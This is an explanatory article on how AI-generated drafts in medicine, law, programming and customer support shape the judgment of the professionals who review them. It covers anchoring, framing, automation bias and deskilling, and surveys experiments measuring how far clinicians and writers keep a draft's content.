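# How AI Drafts Shape the Judgment of the Professionals Who Review Them

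## What changes when a professional reviews an AI draft instead of writing from scratch?

An AI draft is text or code that an AI system produces for a professional to edit, approve or reject before anyone uses it. The system is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue or answer the text it receives. The reviewer is the professional who reads the draft and is responsible for the final version. Doctors, lawyers, programmers and customer support agents now spend part of their working day reviewing material they would have written themselves a few years ago. Researchers want to know whether reviewers' judgment moves towards the draft, whether they catch its errors, how their skill changes over the years, and whether their approval is a real check.

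### Four workflows

Medicine has two common kinds of AI draft. One is a reply to a message sent through a patient portal, the secure website or app attached to the medical record. A language model inside the record system processes the patient's message, sometimes with parts of their history, and places a draft reply in the clinician's inbox. The clinician sends it as is, edits it before sending, or ignores it and writes their own. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of such drafts. The live trials ran mainly in Epic, the leading record system in US hospitals, and often used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

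The other kind is the visit note. In the process that *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes, software records the conversation in the consulting room with consent, a language model turns the recording into a formatted note, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs it. The model extracts the clinical details that will go into the note, as *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* explains, and so leaves out the rest of the conversation.

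A much larger share of US hospitals than of US doctors report using these tools. A hospital can report a tool that only some of its doctors use. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, of which 73% used AI scribes and 42% used AI to generate portal messages. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of US physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 19% used it to draft portal replies. In Britain, *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 598 general practitioners, of whom 40% were using a scribe and another 23% had used one in the past.

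A lawyer typically gives the system a legal question, the facts and some documents, and gets back a memo (an internal analysis of the question) or a brief (a written argument for a court), complete with citations. The lawyer then has to check that the cases exist and support the argument, rework the text and sign it. Lawyers now commonly use AI for some part of their work. The State Bar of Texas (2026) found that 62% of the state's attorneys used it, up from 30% in 2024. The figure was 83% among the more than 700 lawyers covered by Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026). These figures include lawyers who use AI only to search for cases, and fewer use it to draft. According to the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 59% of legal professionals who already use generative AI draft briefs or memos with it; the institute's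 parent company sells legal AI. LawNext (2026), a legal technology news site, reported a survey by the software company 8am in which 43% of those using general-purpose AI tools drafted documents with them and 58% drafted correspondence. Judges are much less likely to draft with AI. In a December 2025 survey of US federal judges, also reported by LawNext, 61.6% of the 112 who responded used some AI tool in their judicial work, but only 1.8%, about two people, used one to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents.

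Programmers review AI drafts of two sizes. The smaller is a code suggestion, usually a line or a few lines long, which appears in the editor as the programmer types and which the programmer can accept with a single keystroke. The larger is a proposed code change. The programmer assigns a task to a coding agent, a system that works through many steps by itself, and the agent writes the code and submits it as a pull request, a bundle of changes with a description attached. A human reviewer comments, the agent revises, and the reviewer merges the change into the project or closes it. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by a company that sells such tools, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in mid-2026 and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, found in April that 40%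 of developers used AI agents daily. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 1,805 recent public pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub and found a visible sign of an AI agent in 21% of them. That figure is best read as a minimum, since code that a programmer pastes in by hand may leave no sign.

In customer support, an "agent" is usually a person, and the AI tools that help agents are called agent assist. Deloitte Digital's *The future of service is the story of now* (2026) defines agent assist as internal AI that adds to the speed, knowledge and performance of human representatives. The tools relevant here follow a live chat and suggest replies, which the agent can send, edit or replace. Roland Berger's *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026), a consultancy study, found that 54% of companies used AI in customer service and that about 55% of those had agent-assist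 tools, or roughly three in ten of all companies surveyed. Oriserve's *Only 11% Contact Centers Trust AI to Work Alone*, a vendor's article, cites a figure of 21% for US contact centres from the research firm ContactBabel. Neither estimate is very firm, and agent assist also includes tools that look up information without drafting replies.

### From choosing to judging

A doctor who writes a reply to a patient from scratch first decides what the patient is really asking, which facts in the record are relevant, what should come first and what can wait. An AI draft already contains those choices, so her job is to judge them instead.

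Suppose a patient writes that she has had headaches since starting a new blood pressure tablet, and that she flies abroad on Friday. The AI draft explains that such headaches often fade within a couple of weeks, suggests drinking plenty of water, and asks her to call if things get worse. Every sentence may be true, but a doctor writing from scratch might have asked for a home blood pressure reading or wanted to settle the matter before the flight. Proofreading the draft won't prompt either thought, because the problem is what the draft leaves out. The same can happen with a memo that competently analyzes whether a supplier broke a contract but never mentions that the deadline for suing has passed, or with a code change that fixes a fault in one file but leaves the same fault in another.

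A draft may also help the professional by mentioning a drug interaction or a precedent they would have forgotten. Someone who has not just spent an hour writing a text may also have more attention left for checking it.

How well a reviewer can check a draft depends largely on what they know apart from it. A doctor checking a visit note can compare it with her memory of the conversation. A lawyer checking a memo may not have read any of the cases it cites, and must either read them, which takes up much of the time the draft saved, or trust the summary. A programmer reviewing an agent's pull request may never have worked through the problem the code is meant to solve. A support agent can see the whole conversation on the screen, but has to check the draft while a customer waits.

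### The terms

Anchoring occurs when a value or answer seen first pulls a later judgment further than its information warrants. If a lawyer privately gives a lawsuit a 20% chance and the draft memo gives it 60%, raising the estimate somewhat is reasonable because the draft is some evidence. Warranted reliance means following a draft as far as its accuracy, compared with the reviewer's own, justifies, and anchoring is any movement beyond that.

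Framing is how a draft directs a reader's attention, through the question it answers, the facts it includes or omits, and the order and emphasis it gives them. The headache reply is an example of framing rather than anchoring, because it contains no number to anchor on.

Convergence means that reviewers' final versions move towards the draft, and so towards one another. Ten doctors who would each have written a different reply send similar ones. This is a loss if the differences reflected useful judgment, but not if they were just errors.

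Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, either by acting on its errors or by missing what it omits. It overlaps with anchoring, but anchoring can also affect a reviewer who checks every line carefully and still settles on an estimate too close to the draft's.

Deskilling is a professional's loss of a skill through lack of practice. Failure to acquire skill happens when a trainee never learns it because the tool did the work that would have taught it. Surveys often don't separate the two. When the American Medical Association asked physicians about "loss of skills", 70% were concerned for current students and residents and 28% for themselves, although students can't lose skills they haven't yet learned. These answers measure concern. To measure deskilling itself, researchers take the tool away and compare professionals' performance with their own earlier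 work. To measure failure to acquire skill, they compare trainees who learned with the tool and trainees who learned without it.

Meaningful oversight is review by a person who has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, and who changes it when it is wrong.

### The measures

The simplest measure is the share of words edited. Researchers often compute it from edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final version. Guo and colleagues found that studies of portal replies commonly use edit distance and message length. The share of words edited is easy to compute for thousands of documents, but it treats all words alike. Adding "not" to a 60-word reply changes under 2% of the words and may reverse the advice, while rewriting the greeting and sign-off can change 20% without affecting the advice. If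 researchers compute the share only for drafts that clinicians chose to use, the average also leaves out the drafts that were bad enough to throw away.

ROUGE is a family of text-overlap scores that computer scientists devised to grade automatic summaries. The basic version, ROUGE-1, measures the share of one text's words that reappear in another. Suppose the draft reads "Please stop the tablets and call us tomorrow" and the doctor changes "stop" to "continue". Seven of the draft's eight words survive, for a score of 0.875, but the instruction is reversed. If she instead sent "Stop the medicine; ring the surgery in the morning", only "stop" and "the" would carry over, for a score of 0.25, even though the advice is the same. ROUGE is therefore a fair guide to how much of the draft's wording a reviewer kept, but it poorly reflects how much of the draft's judgment she accepted.

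For decisions that fall into categories, such as urgent or not urgent, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa. It measures how far two people agree beyond what chance alone would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors sort 100 messages. Both call 20 urgent and 60 not urgent, and they disagree on the other 20, with each doctor calling ten of those urgent. Their observed agreement is 0.80. Each doctor calls 30% of messages urgent, so by chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 of them, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Guo and colleagues reported 0.67 for their own screening of titles and abstracts and called it substantial. A higher kappa among doctors who saw the same draft is a sign that their judgments converged, but it doesn't show whether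 they are right, because kappa rises just as much when everyone copies the same mistake as when a good draft corrects everyone.

The most direct test of automation bias is to put a known mistake into a draft, such as a wrong dose or an invented case, and count how many reviewers catch it. The results are easy to misread. People who suspect a test look harder than they normally would. The planted mistakes may be more obvious than the ones models make, and it is easier to insert a false statement than to identify a true one whose omission would matter. Researchers also need to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects every draft catches every error. And a miss rate of 40% means little unless they know how often the same people make that mistake unaided.

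Where the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight on the draft:

weight on the draft = (final answer − own prior answer) / (draft's answer − own prior answer)

A doctor estimates a patient's risk of a complication at 20%, sees a draft estimate of 60%, and settles on 30%. Her weight on the draft is the share of the gap between the first two estimates that she moved, or (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the draft, and 1 means she adopted its answer. When the first two estimates are close, small changes in her final estimate shift the weight a lot (estimates of 20%, 22% and 24% give a weight of 2), and when they are equal, the weight is undefined.

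Whether a weight of 0.25 on the draft is too much depends on how accurate the doctor and the draft each are. If both estimates are free of systematic bias and their errors are unrelated, the weight on the draft that minimizes expected squared error is the doctor's error variance divided by the sum of her variance and the draft's. If her typical error is 20 points and the draft's is 10, the best weight is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8, so she relied on the draft far too little. If the error sizes are reversed, the best weight is 0.2, so she relied on it slightly too much.

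A more awkward limit is that the formula requires the professional to record an answer before seeing the AI's, which is called judgment-first order. In most offices the professional sees the AI's draft first, which is called draft-first order, so there is no prior answer to put into the formula.

### The missing comparison

Suppose doctors at a hospital change 5% of the words in AI-drafted replies before sending them. They may have agreed with the drafts and would have written much the same, the drafts may have been better than what they would have written, or the drafts may have replaced replies that would have been different but no worse. The hospital's logs would show the same 5% in all three cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what the same doctors, or similar ones, would have written without a draft.

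An experiment can estimate how much a draft changes professionals' decisions. For example, 300 doctors answering the same message could be randomly divided into three equal groups. Suppose 45% of the doctors in a group writing unaided advise a same-day appointment, compared with 75% in a group starting from a draft that advises one. The draft then accounts for about 30 percentage points of the 75% agreement, and the other 45 would probably have been there without it. Someone who looked only at the group with drafts might attribute all 75 to the AI.

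Those 30 points could still be an improvement. To find out, the researchers need a standard independent of the draft, such as a panel of specialists who decide what the right advice is without knowing which replies involved AI. They can also put deliberate errors in some drafts. Reviewers who follow wrong drafts about as readily as right ones are not telling good advice from bad, even if they do well when the draft is right.

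The third group helps distinguish doctors following a draft because it is better from doctors following it because they saw it first. These doctors write down their own advice, then see the same draft, then decide. They end up with the same information as the draft-first group, but in a different order. If 60% of them end up advising the same-day appointment, compared with 75% of the draft-first group, the 15-point gap comes from the order. But part of that gap may come from doctors sticking to the advice they had already written, rather than from the draft's influence on those who saw it first.

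Workplace record systems and code repositories may store the AI draft and the final version, but they rarely show what the professional would have written without the draft. Comparing work from before and after a tool was introduced helps somewhat, though the staff, the caseload and the model may also have changed. If clinicians use drafts mostly for easy messages, we would expect light editing even without anchoring. Experiments can assign drafts at random, but they often use volunteers working on invented cases, where approving a mistake harms no patient or client.

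## Why would a draft pull an expert's judgment towards it?

Psychologists were studying anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later judgments, decades before offices used language models. Most of their experiments use numbers, because a shift in a number is easy to measure. The experiments leave little doubt that anchoring is real, but psychologists agree much less about what causes it. A reviewer may also follow an AI draft for reasons that have little to do with anchoring, such as its polish or the time it saves.

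### Starting from someone else's number

In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their best estimate (Englich, *Blind or Biased?*, 2006). The average estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65 (Kahneman, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, 2011).

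Tversky and Kahneman attributed this pull to insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they are given, move away from it in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon, often at the near edge of the range they find plausible. Suppose a lawyer thinks a claim could reasonably be worth $150,000 to $250,000. She would lower a draft memo's estimate of $400,000 to near $250,000, but raise an estimate of $50,000 only to near $150,000.

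Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this idea into a model that they could test:

adjustment after a given time = steps taken so far × size of each step

If people adjust away from an anchor in steps, those in a hurry should take fewer steps and end up closer to it. Four studies with 898 participants found no such effect. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either half or twice the true length. Estimates were about 1,570 km longer on average after high hints than after low ones, but people given two minutes for the task were not significantly more anchored than people given unlimited time. The test was imperfect, since the group with the time limit answered faster but didn't report feeling more rushed. Still, it gives reviewers little reason to think that considering a draft's number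 for longer will reduce its influence. Looking up the facts is different because it brings in new information.

Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed selective recall instead. To decide whether an anchor could be right, people search their memory for facts that fit it, and those facts then come to mind easily when they settle on an answer. A judge considering a long sentence, for example, thinks of the defendant's previous convictions rather than how little she stole. In the theory's favour, an anchor for a building's height has less effect on estimates of its width, which is hard to explain if the number alone causes the effect. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of its main findings, and Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified. An AI draft may sway a reviewer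 even without selective recall. A memo that values a claim at $400,000 usually gives reasons for that figure, so the reviewer reads a one-sided selection of facts.

People also treat a proposed number as a hint. Someone who asks whether a patient's risk is above 60% seems to have a reason for choosing 60. A number spun on a wheel of fortune can't be a hint, but a draft at work is a serious attempt at the answer, so treating it as a hint is partly sensible. *The debiasing paradox*, a study of judicial bias, cites a meta-analysis of 45 legal experiments in which relevant anchors had larger effects than irrelevant ones. People were presumably right to give the relevant anchors some extra weight, so not all of the difference was bias.

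Anchoring seems to require people to consider a number as a possible answer, which reviewers have to do with a draft's answer. Merely seeing a number does not seem to be enough. *Incidental environmental anchors* reported that a number people happened to see, such as one in a product's name, shifted their sales estimates by 0.30 standard deviations. A large replication in 2018 found a shift of 0.04, which was not distinguishable from zero, and another attempt in 2020 also failed to replicate the effect.

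### Accurate summaries that point different ways

Most AI drafts contain more prose than numbers, and prose can steer a reviewer without stating anything false. In January 2024 Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan published a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA about AI summaries of patient records. Goodman had tried GPT-4 on a small set of anonymised documents. According to EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, a news report on the viewpoint, the same prompt and the same discharge documents produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the patient's history. For one hypothetical patient, the summary of earlier admissions also differed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned a possible heart attack or possible pneumonia.

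A breathless patient's record might include an old abnormal heart tracing and a recent chest infection. One summary could open with the tracing and mention the infection only in the last line, and another could do the reverse. Both would be accurate, but a doctor with ten minutes might order different tests depending on which one they read.

Goodman also found a summary that added the word "fever" to an X-ray report mentioning only chills and a dry cough. This is an error, but it works similarly to framing. Fever completes the usual picture of pneumonia, so a doctor who already has pneumonia in mind could easily miss the mistake.

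The viewpoint shows that summaries of the same patient vary. It didn't measure whether doctors who read different summaries made different decisions, and its authors called for clinical studies to find out. Their worry that decisions could differ is plausible, because proofreading a summary won't reveal what it leaves out. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that once an AI has offered a plausible diagnosis, clinicians may be less likely to consider rarer ones, an effect psychologists call functional fixedness.

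### Polish, effort and attention

Readers may take fluent prose as a sign of accuracy. In a 1999 experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read against the background. This habit has some basis with human writing, since people who write clearly about a subject have often thought clearly about it, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong.

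Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured how readers respond to this polish. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about their political opinions, then edit AI-written paragraphs meant to express the same opinions. Other people, who weren't told that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs on scales from 0 to 100. They rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative than the unassisted ones, and their writers 7.8 points more confident. In a follow-up, 802 readers played a game in which they could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author. They entrusted about 1.6 pence more when AI had helped with the writing. The game didn't test whether the paragraphs were accurate, so we don't know whether the extra trust was deserved.

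Accepting a draft also saves effort. Suppose checking the citations in a memo takes 40 minutes, and one memo in 50 contains an invented case. A lawyer who checks every memo spends about 33 hours for each invented case she finds. That may well be worth it to avoid misleading a court, but a lawyer with a full afternoon might understandably skip the check. If a better model invents a case in only one memo in 500, finding each one takes about 333 hours.

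Some evidence suggests that people keep less of a draft when they have a reason to put in the work. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, asked 400 people to write a short sales pitch for a camera and gave half of them an AI assistant. The typical AI user's pitch took 87% of its three-word sequences from the AI when bonuses depended on quality, but 67% when they depended on originality. Saving effort can't fully explain the pull of a draft, though, because the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment preferred the AI's paragraph in 63% of cases even though they had already finished their own before seeing it.

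Attention can fail even in someone who fully intends to check. If one draft in 200 contains a serious error and a clinician reviews 20 a day, she will encounter such an error about once every two working weeks. AHRQ describes how people monitoring a highly reliable system become less vigilant and miss the few mistakes it makes. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that monitoring gets worse mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't fix it. Much of that research used simulated control tasks, in which an operator watches instruments. Reading prose is different work, but a clinician with a full inbox is also monitoring a mostly reliable system while other tasks wait.

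A more accurate model therefore leaves fewer errors for the reviewer to find, but she probably catches a smaller share of them. The final work can still improve. If errors become ten times rarer and the reviewer misses twice the share of them, a fifth as many get through.

### Experts anchor too

An anchor, a number people see before making an estimate, can sway professionals as well as the students who usually take part in anchoring experiments. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and business students tour a real house and estimate its value. Everyone received an information packet about the house, and the researchers varied the asking price in it. The effect is commonly expressed as an anchoring index, which is the gap between two groups' average estimates divided by the gap between their anchors. The index is 0% if the anchor has no effect and 100% if people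 follow it fully. By Kahneman's account, it was 41% for the agents and 48% for the students, although the agents insisted that the asking price had not influenced them. A later experiment, reported in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67% for estate agents.

An asking price does carry some information, though, because sellers know things about their houses. An agent who gives the price some weight is not necessarily making a mistake. Numbers that carry no information make a cleaner test, and researchers have tried several on judges.

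In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which judges learned of a sentencing demand from a "prosecutor" who was really a computer science student. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered 12 months, or about 36% of the difference between the two demands. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes another experiment, in which judges set the damages for a serious injury. Judges who first had to rule on whether the claim met the court's $75,000 minimum, which it obviously did, awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who did not have to consider the minimum.

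In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Mussweiler and Strack used numbers that participants believed were random. Practising judges and prosecutors, with 13 years' experience on average, read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then read a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, with a note that the number was random. After saying whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, they chose a sentence, and those who saw nine months gave longer ones. In another experiment, participants rolled dice to set the demand themselves, and the researchers had loaded the dice to give a three or a nine. Englich reports that 79% of them called the number irrelevant to their decision, but those who rolled a nine still gave longer sentences. Kahneman puts the average at eight months for those who rolled a nine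 and five for those who rolled a three. The participants in the dice experiment were junior lawyers, although popular retellings often describe them as experienced judges.

In this line of research, senior judges moved towards the anchor about as much as junior lawyers did, but felt more certain of the sentences they chose. Experience may therefore make reviewers more confident without making them less anchored.

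Replications support the existence of anchoring better than the size of some of the original effects. A 2014 project involving many laboratories replicated the effect on general-knowledge questions from *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995), but the raw gaps between estimates made after low and high anchors were smaller. Estimates of Chicago's population were 0.6 million and 5.05 million in the original study, and 1.03 million and 3 million in the replication. Results outside the laboratory look weaker. *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing* had reported a large effect on what residents would pay for equipment to manage rainwater. A 2025 replication put the effect at 3.4%, with a margin of error that included zero. In law, Palo Alto University's summary of the research reports that anchoring is somewhat weaker in criminal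 cases than in civil ones, and that a counter-offer from the other side only partly cancels the first number.

Warning people about anchoring doesn't seem to help. In two attempts to repeat the work in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, telling people about it beforehand did not change how much they anchored.

### How far should a reviewer follow a draft?

All this might suggest that a reviewer should try to ignore the draft, but that would often make her work worse. Suppose a lawyer thinks a claim is worth $200,000 and an AI draft says $300,000. Let Vh and Vd be the error variances of her estimate and the draft's. If she gives the draft a weight of w, and the two estimates are again unbiased with independent errors, the variance of her final error is

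V = (1 − w)²Vh + w²Vd

This is smallest where a slight change in w no longer changes V. Setting the derivative, −2(1 − w)Vh + 2wVd, to zero gives the rule for the best weight from the previous section:

w = Vh / (Vh + Vd)

Say the lawyer's typical error, the square root of her variance, is $30,000. The table compares a strong draft with a weak one.

| | Strong draft | Weak draft |
|---|---|---|
| Draft's typical error | $10,000 | $90,000 |
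| Best weight on the draft | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Best final estimate | $290,000 | $210,000 |
| Typical error at the best weight | $9,500 | $28,500 |
| Typical error if she splits the difference | $15,800 | $47,400 |

A lawyer given the strong draft should give up most of her own view, though she would look badly anchored to anyone who saw only her estimates before and after reading it. The weak draft still helps slightly if she barely moves towards it. Splitting the difference is a poor policy in both cases, even though it feels fair. She would do better to copy the strong draft outright, or never to have read the weak one. In general, if she gives a draft more than twice the best weight, her estimate will be worse than the one she made unaided.

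The formula assumes that her estimate is independent of the draft, which is not true if she reads the draft first. Suppose that seeing $300,000 pulls her estimate 30% of the way towards it, from $200,000 to $230,000, and she still thinks of the result as her own. Because she knows the draft is weak, she then moves only 10% of the remaining gap, to $237,000. She has unknowingly counted the draft twice, giving it a total weight of 0.37. Her typical error is now about $38,000, compared with $30,000 if she had never opened the draft. The best estimate was $210,000, so she should have moved back down from $230,000, away from the draft, which few people would think of doing. The draft also looks better supported than it is, because the gap between the two estimates has shrunk from $100,000 to $70,000.

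With the strong draft, the same 30% pull does almost no harm. She ends up at $293,000, close to the best answer of $290,000, and her typical error hardly changes. Anchoring therefore does the most harm when the draft is poor.

Even if a lawyer makes up her mind before reading the draft, her errors may not be fully independent of the model's. If the client's file exaggerates the losses, it will mislead them both in the same direction, and their agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems. She also rarely knows how far off the model's drafts tend to be on cases like hers. A model may be excellent on routine contract claims and poor on unusual ones, yet write about both in the same confident tone.

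### What survives editing

One might expect editing, especially heavy editing, to remove a draft's influence. As well as the camera pitches, Jo and Raghavan had 200 people write short stories of 250 to 350 words, half of whom had an AI assistant. Everyone first had up to five minutes to plan their story without AI. Of those with the assistant, 91% asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and many opened with the narrator waking up somewhere. The participants then revised them heavily, and the finished stories written with AI were about as varied in wording as those written without it.

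Jo and Raghavan also compared the stories using embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and style. On most of these measures, the AI-assisted stories were still more alike. The researchers interpret this as a lasting similarity in narrative structure and style, though embeddings can't cleanly separate structure from style. In the camera pitches, where people had at most 125 words and a fixed list of features to mention, even the wording stayed more alike.

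People who kept little of the AI's text wrote stories about as varied as those of people working alone, while people who kept a lot wrote less varied ones. Jo and Raghavan didn't assign people to keep more or less of the text, so the difference may partly reflect who chose to rely on the AI. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text.

Opinions are a better test than stories in one respect, because the writer knows what the text is supposed to say. A story has no correct plot, and similar stories may each be good. Röttger and colleagues told participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited it only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were minor. The researchers had planned to measure how much people edited, but people edited so much less than expected that the researchers instead counted whether they edited at all.

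Yet the paragraphs did not match the writers' opinions very well. On a 100-point scale, readers judged the writers' views 4.5 points more extreme from the AI-assisted paragraphs than from those people had written alone. Most writers said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. The differences between AI-assisted and unaided writing were largest when the model was given only a number for how strongly the person agreed with a statement, but they remained when it rewrote a full paragraph by the person. In a second experiment, some of the 669 writers had to acknowledge a warning about such distortions before they edited, but they edited no more than the others.

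One explanation is that the qualities writers like in an AI draft, such as clarity and confidence, also distort their views. Röttger and colleagues had a system choose the version closest to the writer's stance. This cut the added extremity by about half, but it also made the writing seem less clear and confident. The share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own fell from 59% to 49%. A reviewer who judges a draft by how well it reads may likewise accept a distorted view without noticing.

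These experiments show the text moving away from the writer's opinion, but others have found that the opinion itself changes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

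Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people writing about other social issues. Attitudes again shifted towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice that it was biased. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect. The shift was also larger than the information in the suggestions could explain. This helps distinguish bias from warranted reliance, because someone persuaded by a good argument has not necessarily made a mistake.

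The participants in these writing experiments were mostly not experts, and nobody was relying on what they wrote. Röttger and colleagues point out that people with more at stake might read AI text more carefully and edit it more. A doctor may also know enough to reject a poor draft that a volunteer would accept. But the participants in the Röttger study were editing statements of their own opinions, which no one could know better than they did.

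## Do clinicians' replies to patients keep the judgment in the AI draft?

Doctors answering patients have expert knowledge and a strong reason to be careful, unlike the volunteers in most writing experiments. Researchers have studied how doctors use AI drafts, both in simulations with invented patients and in hospitals' live record systems. The results seem contradictory at first, because doctors in simulations kept most of the drafts' content, while doctors in hospitals more often discarded the drafts and wrote their own replies.

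### Six oncologists, with and without drafts

The first direct test took place at a Boston hospital in 2023. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 100 short scenarios about cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom. An oncologist edited the scenarios to make them realistic, and GPT-4 drafted a reply to each question. Six experienced radiation oncologists first answered the messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts to make them clinically acceptable to send. Each doctor handled 26 cases in both stages, and 56 of the 100 cases went to two doctors so the researchers could compare their answers.

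The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words. The drafts averaged 169 words and the edited replies 160, so editing shortened them by only about 5%. Two other physicians recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to include instructions to come in, whether urgent or not, or a description of something the doctor would do. They were more likely to include lengthy patient education, self-care suggestions and a contingency plan in case things got worse.

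The overall mix of content in the edited replies did not differ significantly from that in the drafts (p = 0.81), but it did differ significantly from that in the replies the same doctors had written without a draft (p < 0.0001). Doctors who answered the same message also agreed much more about what to include when they edited a draft, with average kappa rising from 0.10, barely better than chance, to 0.52.

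Chen and colleagues concluded that doctors might be adopting the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own, and suggested automation bias and anchoring as causes. They also saw more consistent and informative replies as a benefit. In 77% of cases, the doctors reported that the draft made them more efficient.

The doctors also rated how dangerous the drafts would be if sent unedited. Of 156 ratings, 11 indicated a risk of severe harm and one a risk of death, usually because the draft got the urgency of the problem wrong or failed to convey it. These ratings don't measure how much dangerous advice survived editing, because a doctor who considered a draft dangerous had presumably noticed the problem and would fix it.

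### Did the doctors change their minds?

The Boston study is good evidence that drafts change what patients read, but weaker evidence that they change what doctors think.

The researchers found no clear difference in content between the drafts and the edited replies (p = 0.81), but with only six doctors, that doesn't prove the content was the same. They also compared the total number of replies containing each kind of content. If doctors removed an instruction to come in from ten replies and added one to ten others, the totals would not change, although 20 patients would get advice that differed from the draft.

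Doctors can also agree more without making any new decisions. Suppose half the drafts include a contingency plan, and two doctors always leave it in and never add one to the other drafts. They agree in every case, so kappa for contingency plans is 1, even if neither considered whether any of the patients needed one.

The low agreement without drafts partly reflects how differently doctors write. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) collected replies from three clinicians to each of 40 messages and estimated that using a colleague's reply as a draft would save a clinician only 24% of the editing. The clinicians agreed especially little on when to include contingency plans, and some thought such plans burdened patients more than they helped. GPT-4 often included these plans in the Boston study, so the doctors there probably converged in part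 on a question where they have reasons to differ.

The instructions may have mattered too. Chen and colleagues asked the doctors to make the drafts clinically acceptable, and a doctor can find advice acceptable even if she would not have given it. That seems a more natural explanation than six specialists changing their minds about common symptoms. Either way, a patient gets different care if her doctor would have told her to come in but she instead receives acceptable advice about managing at home.

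All six doctors wrote their own replies to the same messages before they saw the drafts. That should have made them harder to sway, so the shift is more striking. But because the drafts always came second, fatigue or familiarity with the cases could also have contributed. The study also had no independent standard for the right advice, so we can't tell whether the doctors followed the drafts because the drafts were better.

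### When the drafts made the answers better

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), an experiment at an Indian eye hospital, compared the quality of answers written with and without AI drafts. Nine eye surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third typed instructions for the model to revise its draft. Every surgeon worked in all three ways, in random order. Their colleagues then rated the answers without knowing how they had been written.

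| | Written from scratch | Draft edited by hand | Draft revised by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Average time | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Drafts changed | – | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Answers rated harmful, out of 144 | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The colleagues rated the answers that started from drafts as more accurate, more complete and safer. By that standard, the doctors were mostly right to follow the drafts. But the comparison favoured the AI in some ways. The questions were general, so doctors couldn't use their knowledge of a particular patient, and an answer of 90 characters, about 15 words, is unlikely to seem complete. Doctors also left most of the drafts unchanged, so the ratings largely measure GPT-4o's writing. No one rated the original drafts separately, so we can't tell whether the doctors' editing improved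 them.

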